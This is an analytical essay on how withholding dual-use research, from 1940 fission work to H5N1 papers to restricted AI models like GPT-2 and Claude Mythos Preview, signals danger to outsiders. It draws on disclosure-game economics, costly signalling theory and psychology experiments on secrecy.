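# What withholding research signals about its danger to the public and to rivals

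## What does it mean to withhold research, and who notices?

Withholding research means keeping back all or part of it: the fact that the work exists, its result, its method, or the thing it produced. Scientists usually publish their work. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that life science funders increasingly require researchers to make their data public, and that universities seldom give tenure for unpublished work. But some research is dual-use, meaning that it can be used for both good and harm. Scientists, journals, governments and AI companies have occasionally decided that publishing such research in full would do more harm than good.

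Withholding can be partial. An editor can redact a paper, printing it without the details a reader would need to repeat the work. A company can stage a release, publishing weaker or smaller versions first and watching for harm before it publishes stronger ones. Or whoever holds the research can manage access, sharing it only with people and organisations they have vetted.

Outsiders can often tell that someone is withholding research, even when they cannot see the research itself. Withholding is then a signal, an act from which others draw conclusions about something they cannot see, whether or not anyone meant to send one. Those conclusions may be wrong, so perceived danger, meaning how dangerous outsiders believe the work to be, can be much higher or lower than the danger the work proves to have.

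Much of the evidence comes from four episodes. Between 1939 and 1942, physicists tried to stop publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium that made atomic bombs possible. In 2011, a US advisory board asked two groups of virologists to cut details from papers on H5N1 bird flu. In February 2019, OpenAI, an AI laboratory, declined to release the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text. In April 2026, Anthropic, another AI company, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, and gave it only to selected organisations.

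### What can be held back

If someone hides the existence of the work, outsiders don't know to ask about it. If only the result is secret, outsiders know about the experiment but not how it came out. If only the method is secret, they know the finding but have no way to repeat it. If only the product is withheld, such as a virus or a trained model, a capable reader can still try to build another.

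| Case | Existence | Result | Method | Thing produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fission research, from mid-1940 | secret | secret | secret | none yet |
| H5N1 papers, December 2011 | public | public | secret, on the board's advice | not in dispute |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | public | public | paper public, training code and dataset secret | small model public, full model secret |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | public | public | details public only for flaws already patched | selected organisations only |

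The physicists withheld the most. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the findings they kept out of print in 1940 included calculations for a working reactor, a measurement of how weakly carbon absorbs neutrons, and a paper predicting the element later named plutonium. In virology, the U.S. government's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) recommended that two papers publish their general conclusions and leave out only the details that would let someone replicate the experiments. By March 2012, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)wanted revised versions of both papers published, according to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) came with a technical paper and a much smaller model, but not the full model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training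 that the model needs to work.

So in three of the four cases everybody got an existence proof, which showed that something could be done but not how to do it. Only the American physicists withheld the existence proof too.

Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, divides the layers more finely, into eight grades of availability: an idea, concept papers, pseudocode, detailed papers, training data, trained models, source code and a ready-made product. The fewer details researchers share, the more expertise an outsider needs to reproduce the work. But attention does not follow this scale of difficulty. OpenAI had described GPT-2 in a paper that anyone could read, yet it "catapulted itself into the public eye" with a model it would not release, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

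### Announced withholding and silence

OpenAI announced what it was withholding and why, citing "concerns about malicious applications", which gave outsiders a reason they could believe or disbelieve. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) went further. For many flaws that software makers had not yet fixed, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but anyone who later sees the text can check that the two match. Readers could see that particular secrets existed, and roughly how many, without learning what they were.

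After the summer of 1940, American physicists withheld some of their fission research without announcing it. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee circulated the papers by mail, approved the innocuous ones and held the rest. Physicists abroad could detect this only by noticing that papers they expected had not appeared.

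When researchers announce that they are withholding work, everyone who follows the news hears about it. If they withhold it without saying so, only people who expected to see it will notice. In practice those people are specialists, who are also the most likely rivals.

### Motives that look alike

In late January 1939, Columbia University received a telegram from Paris that read "Joliot's experiments secret". A secretary opened it by mistake, and its contents reached Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had been urging secrecy about nuclear chain reactions since 1935. He took it for the ordinary caution of scientists who do not want a competitor to use a hint and publish first. He also guessed correctly that Frédéric Joliot's group was working on fission, though the telegram did not support that conclusion. Weart found that Joliot had barely begun those experiments, and nobody now knows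 what the telegram referred to.

Others had already misread Szilard's motives. In Britain in the mid-1930s, he patented his chain-reaction idea and got the government to make the patent secret, because he feared the idea could lead to explosives thousands of times stronger than ordinary bombs. Leading British physicists suspected that he wanted money.

At least five motives can lie behind the same closed door:

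- **Safety**, as with Szilard's patent.
- **Military advantage.** After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on anything remotely of military interest.
- **Commercial advantage.** An inventor who describes an invention in public before seeking a patent can lose the right to one, which gives scientists a reason to hide discoveries, as *Guidance for reconciling patent rights and disclosure of findings at scientific meetings* explains.
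- **Priority**, the wish to be first, and to get the credit.
- **Doubt about the result**, or dislike of it.

Scientists often withhold research for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* cites a survey of more than 2,000 academic life scientists in which 20 percent had delayed a publication by over six months. Of those, 28 percent, or about one in eighteen of everyone surveyed, had done so to slow the spread of results that they or their sponsors did not want.

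For AI companies, the nearest thing to such a survey is a set of forecasts. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of these, 17 expected companies or governments to reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills increasingly for internal use. Asked why, researchers talked about competitive advantage in 12 interviews, scarce computing power in 10, and security in 6. The security answers included the worry that competitors would copy a released model by training on its outputs, which is also a commercial concern. These are predictions about a particular kind of model, not records of actual decisions, but they suggest that an outsider who hears "safety" should not assume it is the whole reason.

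Outsiders also cannot tell whether a company is sincere by looking at who profits. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a game-theoretic study of release timing, treats delay as a disadvantage to the laboratory. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic model of the same kind of decision, notes that restricted access also protects subscription revenue and usage data, whether or not it makes anyone safer. A sincere company and a cynical one may therefore behave identically. People interpreted OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in both ways. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that many academics thought the model was nothing special and saw no reason for secrecy except media hype. Six months later, MIT Technology Review found that people still disagreed over whether the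 decision was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt.

### Information hazards and attention hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied most of the vocabulary for this subject. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The danger may come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or from a bare idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, whose details a well-prepared developer could work out alone.

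An attention hazard can arise even when every fact involved is already public. Bostrom reasons that someone who wants to do harm has countless ways to do it, most of them poor, and must search for a long time to find a good one. Anyone who points to a few especially potent options shortens that search. A government that constantly talks about defending against viruses, for example, may draw its enemies' attention to viruses as weapons.

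Concealment can also signal that an idea is valuable. Bostrom writes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer its value and put more effort into it. He illustrates the general pattern with *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. This is thin evidence about weapons research, and Bostrom, who was cataloguing possible harms, explicitly declined to estimate how often they occur. His warning is also about "clumsy" suppression, which leaves open whether undetected secrecy does the same damage.

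Lewis and colleagues add that timing matters, because a public dispute over whether to publish a finding draws attention to it and shows bad actors which approaches experts fear most.

### Who is watching

People who notice that research has been withheld tend to confuse its capability, meaning what it can do, with its danger. Danger also depends on who can obtain the research, what else they would need, and whether anyone has a defence. Biological information that is hazardous in the hands of a rogue state can be harmless in the hands of a terrorist who lacks the means to use it.

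One of the redacted bird flu papers described a virus that was not highly pathogenic, so the redaction was not a measure of that virus's deadliness. The board's acting chair had to explain why the board wanted to redact it anyway, according to Asia Research News' *The NSABB explains its recommendations for influenza papers*. OpenAI feared that GPT-2 would be used to produce fake text cheaply and in bulk. In the same post, it conceded that the model's scores on tasks like translation and summarisation were far from the best available, so a reader who took the secrecy as a sign of an all-round breakthrough inferred too much. Danger and capability are harder to separate in Mythos Preview, because its skill at breaking software is both, and Anthropic could hardly warn of one without advertising the other.

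The public is the audience least able to check how dangerous withheld research is, and it typically mistakes a precaution for a measurement of the danger. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and for safety they kept its genetic sequence out of public databases. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism that made it, their tests contradicted the claims about its novelty and its resistance to antitoxins. Secrecy had limited how many groups could work on the toxin, which helped the exaggerated claim of danger persist.

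Rivals, whether states, companies or other laboratories, look for research they can use, and they can mistake fear of a technology for a sign of its promise. Lewis and colleagues write that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought such weapons useful and began its own programme. This example supports the point only by analogy, because it involved a public renunciation rather than a withheld paper. Rivals can also make the opposite mistake. Szilard wrote to Joliot in February 1939 that a cable about secrecy might follow. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed that the idea of secrecy had been dropped, and they published.

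People who want to misuse research may mistake a dangerous technology for one they could use. American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological programme, according to the same account, but even state weapons programmes struggled to spread lethal toxins widely. Everyone else benefits when a terrorist wastes years on an unworkable weapon, so the harm comes from those who correctly infer from the signal what they could use.

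### Attackers, defenders and the missing signal

Security researchers usually ask whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, written in the aftermath of GPT-2, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) gave this question its standard form for AI. They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another, and whether they could understand and apply it. They ask the same about defenders, and also how many people would work on a fix, whether an effective fix exists, and what it would cost to spread.

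Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers depends on the field. A software maker can often write a patch within weeks and install it over the internet, so publishing a flaw after a short delay tends to favour defence. Publishing a centrifuge blueprint, by contrast, does not help anyone design a bunker. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits that people cannot change quickly, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, on security grounds alone, publishing AI research would do net harm in a significant fraction of cases. They expected publication to matter most to people skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves.

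Recent work models these factors mathematically. Landolt and colleagues consider a laboratory that can give defenders a model before attackers get it, and find that the gap between the two sides matters more than the level they share. Commey asks whom a restriction delays. If sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ per year, their expected wait is 1/λ years. Restriction gives them an advantage in access over ordinary defenders exactly when they find substitutes at a higher rate than those defenders do.

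None of this work considers what people learn from the decision to withhold research. Shevlane and Dafoe account for how publication alarms defenders, but not for how a refusal to publish alarms or tempts everyone else. In Landolt and colleagues' game, both players see the full state of play, so neither has anything to infer. Commey's actors do not learn from each other's acquisitions.

The omission matters because a signal could change the model's inputs. In Commey's equations, an adversary who values access more puts in more effort and finds a substitute sooner, but that value is fixed. A dramatic refusal to publish could raise it by convincing adversaries that access is worth more than they thought. Commey's illustrative rate at which adversaries find a substitute is 0.95 a year, an expected wait of about twelve and a half months. If the signal raised that rate by a quarter, the wait would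 fall to about ten months. Whether real announcements have an effect that large is unknown, since Commey lists the time such adversaries need among the quantities that nobody has yet measured.

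## What should an observer infer from silence?

A withheld result is more likely to be dangerous than a published one only if researchers withhold dangerous results at a higher rate than harmless ones. How much more likely depends on how far apart the two rates are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the amount.

### Counting the harmless secrets

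Suppose a field produces 1,000 results, of which 100, or 10%, are dangerous. Researchers withhold 90 of the dangerous results. They also withhold 90 of the 900 harmless ones, perhaps to protect a patent or because they doubt the data. An observer who knows only that researchers withheld a result should think it 50% likely to be dangerous, because 90 of the 180 withheld results are.

If researchers withhold more harmless results but still withhold the same 90 dangerous ones, the probability that a withheld result is dangerous falls. When they withhold 60% of the harmless results, the withheld results include 540 harmless ones and 90 dangerous ones, so the probability is 14%. When they withhold 90% of the harmless results, it falls to 10%, the observer's initial estimate.

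| Share of harmless results withheld | Chance that a withheld result is dangerous | Chance that a published result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 14% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |

The observer multiplies the odds of danger before the news by the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which researchers withhold dangerous results divided by the rate at which they withhold harmless ones. In the top row, odds of 1 to 9 times a ratio of 9 give even odds. In the bottom row the ratio is 1, so the odds don't change.

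The bottom row is an example of pooling, which means treating dangerous and harmless cases alike so that the treatment doesn't reveal which is which. This has a large drawback, because researchers in that row hide 810 harmless results to disguise 90 dangerous ones.

The inference also depends on how common dangerous results are in the field. If only 1% of results are dangerous, and researchers withhold 90% of those and 10% of the rest, there is about an 8% chance that a withheld result is dangerous. An observer who overestimates the share of dangerous results in a field will also overestimate the chance that a withheld one is dangerous.

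Real observers rarely know these rates, but they can often tell whether the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The telegram about Joliot's experiments is an example, because physicists hid hints from competitors regardless of what they were working on.

### Unravelling

The example above treats the rates as fixed, but a laboratory can anticipate how outsiders will interpret its silence and may publish to avoid a bad impression. Economists have worked out the consequences of similar behavior in markets where sellers know more than their customers.

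In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller can leave the box unlabelled or write something vague, but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty. If it held three apples, the seller would have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. Sellers who expect buyers to think this way might as well state the true number. Grossman assumed no repeat customers, to make concealment as tempting as possible, and still found that full disclosure was the best policy.

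For dangerous research the scale is reversed, because a laboratory usually wants outsiders to think its work is less dangerous. Suppose that danger is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, that each laboratory knows its own value, and that publishing proves it. If outsiders assume that a silent laboratory is average, at 0.5, every laboratory below 0.5 will publish. Those still silent now average 0.75, so the ones between 0.5 and 0.75 look more dangerous than they are, and they publish too. The average rises to 0.875, then to 0.94, and so on until every laboratory with a value below 1 has published and outsiders treat any silence as a danger of 1. This process is called unravelling.

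Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any piece of data about a product but can't misreport it. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". In a second version, the buyer has time for only a few facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of these. By the same reasoning, if a company wants to look safe and describes five of its twenty safety tests, the other fifteen were probably no more reassuring than the worst of the five.

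Milgrom pointed out that this argument requires the buyer to know when the salesman is concealing something. He suggested studying a salesman whose stock of data the buyer can't verify, but left that to others.

### When some silence is innocent

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. He answered that investors can't distinguish a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who doesn't have one. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds the same pattern in several later models, where unravelling fails when outsiders don't know how much evidence someone has and that person can't prove they have none.

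Laboratories also stay silent for reasons unrelated to danger. Suppose half of them do, and the other half publish whenever publishing makes them look less dangerous than silence would. Let *t* be the level of danger above which this second half stays silent.

Out of 100 laboratories, 50 are silent for unrelated reasons, and their average danger is 0.5. Of the other 50, a share of 1 − *t* stays silent to avoid looking dangerous, and the average danger of these is (1 + *t*)/2. Averaging over everyone who is silent gives

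(2 − *t*²) / (2(2 − *t*)).

A laboratory exactly at the threshold looks equally dangerous whether it publishes or not, so this average must equal *t*. That gives *t*² − 4*t* + 2 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Laboratories whose danger is below 0.59 publish, and outsiders who see silence should infer a danger of 0.59.

Silence raises the estimate only from 0.5 to 0.59, whereas full unravelling would raise it to 1. About 71 of the 100 laboratories are silent, and 50 of those have nothing to hide. The other 21 have an average danger of 0.79. Because observers cannot tell the two groups apart, the 21 look safer than they are and the 50 look somewhat more dangerous.

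If *q* is the share of laboratories that are silent for reasons unrelated to danger, the same calculation gives an inferred danger of 1/(1 + √*q*). Even a small *q* makes a large difference. The inferred danger drops from 1 to 0.91 when *q* is 1%, and to 0.69 when *q* is 20%.

A drawback to publishing has a similar effect. Suppose every laboratory can publish, but dislikes doing so as much as looking 0.1 more dangerous. Laboratories with a danger level above 0.8 then stay silent, and outsiders infer a level of 0.9 from silence. The most dangerous laboratories have too little to gain from showing that they are slightly better than the worst. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes the same effect among sellers of information that goes out of date. The older the information, the less an extra day of age matters, so sellers of stale information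 won't pay to prove its exact age.

In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) treat innocent silence and the cost of publishing as a single cost that only the sender knows. If that cost is zero for some senders and infinite for the rest, the result is Dye's model. They also show that, contrary to a common belief, a cost is not always enough to stop unravelling. When very bad cases are frequent enough, being mistaken for one is so damaging that senders will publish despite the cost. This suggests that silence should worry observers more in fields where the worst results are catastrophic.

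Bertomeu and colleagues then fitted their model to companies' earnings forecasts. Many of the forecasts were bad news, which simpler models rule out because they predict that a manager with bad news will keep quiet. The data fit better if what a company loses by disclosing varies from company to company and investors can't see it. Outsiders who study withheld research are in much the same position, since they rarely know what a laboratory would lose by publishing.

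The threshold can also move. A laboratory whose research has a danger of 0.7 stays silent while outsiders infer 0.59. If an accident elsewhere raises their estimate to 0.8, the laboratory will publish to show that its work is less dangerous than that. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, note that when managers answer bad news with reassuring information, investors can infer that they must have been holding it back.

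### Why pooling is hard to keep up

If everyone withheld their results, whether harmless or dangerous (pooling), silence would not signal danger. But anyone with a harmless result can gain by publishing it, and each harmless result published makes the remaining silence look more like a sign of danger.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example of an AI adviser that harms the defender it is trying to help. An attacker doesn't know whether the defender is strong or weak, but the defender's AI does. When the defender is strong, the AI can prove it, and the attacker gives up. But the attacker can then infer weakness whenever the AI offers no proof, and on average the defender ends up worse off than without the AI. The remedy is to commit the AI in advance to revealing nothing in either case, because otherwise nobody would believe that its silence was neutral.

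When a laboratory decides case by case what to withhold, outsiders can learn something from its silence. The silence is uninformative only if they believe the laboratory would have been silent anyway, for instance because a rule covers the whole category of work.

### Laboratories that want to look dangerous

Danger often implies capability, and capability attracts investors, customers and recruits. So a laboratory may want outsiders to think its work is more dangerous. It can publish evidence of the danger, such as test results or demonstrations, without releasing the product.

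The calculation reverses if laboratories want to look dangerous. When half of all laboratories are silent for unrelated reasons, the others publish their proof only if their research has a danger above 0.41, and outsiders should infer a danger of 0.41 from silence.

| Share silent for unrelated reasons | Danger inferred if laboratories want to look harmless | Danger inferred if they want to look dangerous |
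|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.49 |

An observer therefore has to know whether a laboratory wants to look harmless or dangerous before inferring anything from its silence. If laboratories are evenly split between the two aims, the effects cancel and the inferred danger stays at 0.5.

A company may want regulators to think its model is safe and, at the same time, investors to think it is powerful. Economists have no general prediction for what happens when the party holding the information has mixed aims. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) shows that across a broad class of such games, the outcome can be full, partial, or no disclosure. In one of its examples, a buyer keeps quiet about how much she wants something because the seller would charge her more if he knew.

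Grossman's and Milgrom's economic models assume that people can stay silent but can't lie, so they don't cover a company that announces, without proof, that its AI model is too dangerous to release. If a reputation for danger is valuable and companies lose nothing by making the announcement, those with harmless models will make it too. Observers should then ignore it unless they have another reason to believe it. The reason usually given is the money the company gives up by not releasing the model.

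### When is giving up a release costly enough to believe?

A costly signal is one that people believe because sending it falsely would cost too much. The classic account is Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't see how productive applicants are, but can see how much education they have. In Spence's example, each worker in one group is worth 1 to an employer, and each worker in the other is worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 1/2, because the more productive workers find it easier.

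Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education, and 1 to everyone else. Getting that education costs a less productive worker 1.5, which leaves 0.5, less than the 1 they would have without it. It costs a more productive worker 0.75, which leaves 1.25, more than the 1 they would have without it. Only the more productive workers get the education, so employers are right to pay educated workers more, even though in this model education teaches nothing.

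The signal works because it costs one group less than the other; a high cost alone is not enough. Spence argues that if education cost both groups the same, both would get the same amount and employers would learn nothing from it.

Withholding a model is informative only if it costs less for a company whose model is dangerous. The cost may be lower because releasing a dangerous model can lead to lawsuits, regulation and harm that the company's own staff would regret. For example, suppose a release is worth $100 million in sales, but would also cause the company $60 million in expected losses if the model is dangerous. Withholding a dangerous model then costs $40 million, while withholding a harmless one costs the full $100 million. If a reputation for having a dangerous and powerful model is worth $70 million, a company gains by withholding a dangerous model and loses by withholding a harmless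 one, so observers can infer that a withheld model is dangerous.

If the company would bear none of the harm, withholding would cost it the same whether or not the model was dangerous. Observers could then learn nothing about the danger from its decision to withhold, however much revenue it gave up.

It also breaks down if withholding becomes cheap:

- **Scarce computing power.** If the company could serve only half its customers anyway, a release is worth $50 million. A company with a harmless model then also gains by withholding it. Several of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to hold models back for this reason.
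- **Publicity.** If the attention is worth $110 million, it more than covers the lost sales. An analysis from Fudan University holds that Anthropic's safety narrative strengthens its position in the market, which would reduce what the company gives up.
- **Scarcity.** A company that sells to a few selected customers, who may pay more for something their competitors can't get, recovers part of the revenue.

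A developer also gives up little by delaying a release briefly. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Anthropic released a public model of the Mythos class on 9 June, about two months after it restricted Mythos Preview. The company said it had become more confident in its guardrails, which block answers in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In April, outsiders could not have known whether the restriction would last two months or two years, so they could not have judged how much Anthropic was giving up.

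CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguished four kinds of costly signal in a 2023 brief on AI. Tying hands means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Sunk costs are paid at the start, and installment costs are paid over time. Reducible costs are paid at the start but can be recovered later, depending on what the sender does. Withholding a model looks most like an installment cost, because the company loses sales for as long as the restriction lasts. Observers should therefore learn more from the sixth month of a restriction than from its announcement.

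Even an expensive signal may reveal little about future behavior. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty is that an aggressive government could behave well now if it expected to gain far more by breaking its word later. Another is that governments and the people in them change. Both problems apply to companies. Giving up $100 million on this year's model is weak evidence about what a company will do with one worth $10 billion, or under a different chief executive. Patell and Guest add that an inconclusive signal can still be useful, because a rival that is already unsure of the threat may need only a little reassurance.

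Reputation can help make a warning credible even when a company sacrifices little by issuing it. Spence's job seekers enter the market too rarely to become known for honesty, but AI companies release models repeatedly. If a company calls a model dangerous and outsiders later find it harmless, they can discount the company's next warning.

Signals also change their meaning as more people use them. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists this as a problem, along with how easily a signal can be faked. By April 2026 AI companies were restricting several of their most capable models, including GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos, and a TIME article listed in CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) treated this as a trend. An observer can't explain such a trend just by counting restrictions. Companies may be restricting more harmless models, which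 would make each restriction weaker evidence of danger. Or more models may be dangerous, in which case restrictions are as informative as before and the observer should start from higher odds of danger.

### What the models leave out

Grossman's seller can prove the number of apples at no cost. Proving a claim about dangerous research may itself create the hazard, because the surest way to show that a method works is to publish it. Claims about the most dangerous work are therefore the hardest to verify. Auditors and regulators can help as intermediaries. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies give them some sensitive details of unreleased models first, then release those details to the public after a short delay. It also notes that outsiders can learn from indirect evidence, such as a company moving staff and computing power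 towards internal use.

The models assume that the sender knows the truth, but the sender can be wrong. The researchers who withheld the botulinum toxin's sequence, for example, were apparently mistaken about its danger. Their secrecy was evidence of what they believed, and an observer had to judge separately how likely they were to be right.

Signaling models also assume a single sender with a single view, whereas a company has thousands of employees who may disagree with it and talk to reporters. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. Outsiders may even be mistaken about who the sender is. The Go-playing program AlphaGo was made by DeepMind, a British-based company owned by the American company Alphabet. Patell and Guest cite research in which Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo's abilities as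 an extension of American state power. Such observers might see a company's decision to withhold a model as a government's decision.

Finally, the observers in these models know how common danger is and how often laboratories are silent for other reasons, and they reason correctly from both. They also notice every silence, although only a small circle of specialists could have noticed the missing fission papers of 1940. Grossman's buyer has to see an unlabelled box, imagine what a seller with three apples would have done, and conclude that there are none. Only experiments can show whether ordinary people reason this way.

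## Do people overrate what is kept secret?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested how people interpret silence in a laboratory game where a sender could disclose or withhold information that a receiver wanted. Senders disclosed good news but withheld bad news, so the full unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom predicted did not happen. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. How much senders withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were correct on average.

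When outsiders are not suspicious enough, dangerous laboratories benefit from silence. In the earlier example of laboratories whose danger ranges from 0 to 1, fully sceptical outsiders ended up treating any silence as a danger of 1. If they assume a danger of only 0.6 instead, every laboratory above 0.6 can look safer than it is by staying silent. Those laboratories have an average danger of 0.8, so outsiders underrate them by 0.2 on average, and the most dangerous by 0.4.

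Experimenters can easily give players feedback in a laboratory game, but people outside the lab rarely get it. Those who follow virology or AI seldom learn what a silent group was holding back, and may wait decades to find out. They are therefore more like the players who got no feedback, and those players trusted silence too much.

### The word "secret"

In three experiments on how Americans judge foreign policy information, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (*The Secrecy Heuristic*, 2014) found that people treat secrecy as a sign of quality. This is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that people use when a question is hard to answer directly.

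A press report, *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), gives figures for two of the experiments. In the first, 97 Americans recruited online played a State Department adviser deciding whether to support four foreign politicians. They read one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each. The researchers told some participants that the unfavourable facts were classified and the favourable ones public, and told the rest the reverse. On a scale of 1 to 5, support averaged 2.53 when the unfavourable facts were classified and 3.01 when the favourable ones were.

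In the second study, 56 students at the University of Colorado read two real policy papers about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru. One came from the State Department and the other from the National Security Council, which advises the president. Only one of the two carried a "declassified" stamp. Students who thought the council's paper had been secret rated its quality 8 out of 11 on average, while those who thought it had always been public rated it 6.89.

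The psychologists described the third experiment in their New York Times article, *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* People read a real 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Those who believed it had been secret found it more accurate and useful and thought the council's decisions were wiser.

These effects are modest and the samples are small. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports average quality ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information, a gap of about half a point on an 11-point scale.

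It's also unclear whether the participants made a mistake. According to the press report, a document's classification logically had nothing to do with its quality. That was true in the experiments, because the researchers assigned the labels, but the participants didn't know this. Richey notes that one reason the psychologists gave for the habit is that secret information is sometimes better. Someone who can't check the facts in a memo might sensibly put more trust in one that a government bothered to protect. The participants rated documents more highly when they saw the label, but to show that they rated them too highly, the researchers would also have needed to know how much better secret documents usually are.

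The participants could read the documents, whereas outsiders can't examine a withheld virus or AI model. The nearest equivalent in research is a redacted paper, which still has text to judge. The label might matter more when observers have little else to judge by, but these experiments didn't test that. They also measured how good people thought the information was, not how dangerous they thought it was.

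*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) is closer to the case of a company that describes a model it won't release. It examines cases where officials reveal part of a secret, for example by speaking to reporters anonymously. Based on two survey experiments, it argues that partial disclosure can increase public support for military action because people infer that the policy is succeeding.

### Why people miss silence but notice a refusal

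Players in the disclosure game gave silence too little weight, while readers of the stamped memos gave secrecy extra weight. These findings can both be true because the tasks require different amounts of thought. To distrust silence, people have to ask what the sender could have said and why they didn't say it. People who see a "declassified" stamp can tell right away that someone in government once thought the document worth protecting.

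An open refusal seems to work more like the stamp. In *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, John, Barasz and Norton (2016) ran seven experiments on people who choose to withhold information about themselves. Observers judged voluntary withholders harshly, mainly because they trusted them less. The withholders didn't expect this.

PBS describes one of these experiments, in which participants acting as employers chose between two job candidates. One admitted getting an F in school and the other declined to answer. The second candidate couldn't have done worse than an F, yet participants picked the first 89% of the time. They thought both had probably failed but found the one who declined to answer less trustworthy. So these participants assumed the worst when someone refused to answer, which many players in the disclosure game failed to do when someone stayed silent.

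None of these studies compared an announced refusal with silence about the same fact, and they differ in other ways, so this explanation is still a guess. If it's right, people will tend to overrate research like GPT-2, which OpenAI announced it was withholding, and underrate research like the American fission work of 1940, which disappeared from the journals without an announcement.

### Wanting what someone has banned

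People may also want something more because they can't have it. Psychologists call this reactance. When someone threatens a freedom, people value it more and try to restore it. A competing idea, balance theory, predicts that people side with those they like, so a ban by a group they respect should make the banned material less appealing.

*The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change* (Worchel, Arnold and Baker, 1975) tested both ideas on 194 students at the University of North Carolina. An experimenter told small groups that they would hear a recorded speech. One speech argued that police should never be allowed on campus, which most students opposed. The other argued for mixed dormitories, which most supported. The experimenter then said that an outside group had objected and that the students couldn't hear the speech.

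The experimenter told some students that the objectors were the campus YM-YWCA, which students liked, and told others that they were the John Birch Society, a right-wing group that students disliked. Half the students also heard that the objectors had just finished a two-year study of the subject and wanted to withhold the speech until they had analysed the results.

In seven of the eight combinations, the ban made students more eager to hear the speech. Students rated their desire to hear it from 1 (very strong) to 21 (very weak). For the dormitory speech, those who still expected to hear it averaged about 10.5, while those who had learned of the ban averaged between 4.9 and 5.9, depending on who had imposed it.

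The students' opinions also moved, although they never heard the speech. On a similar scale, where 21 meant complete disagreement, students who expected to hear the police speech averaged 16.4, compared with about 11 when the John Birch Society had banned it.

The exception was the police speech when the YM-YWCA banned it and appeared to have expertise. Those students became less eager to hear the speech, and their opinion of its message barely changed. This case most resembles a safety decision, in which a respected expert withholds something the audience already considers bad. The experiment therefore gives no simple prediction for dangerous research. A virologist who thinks an experiment is valuable and a member of the public who thinks it reckless could react to the same redaction in opposite ways.

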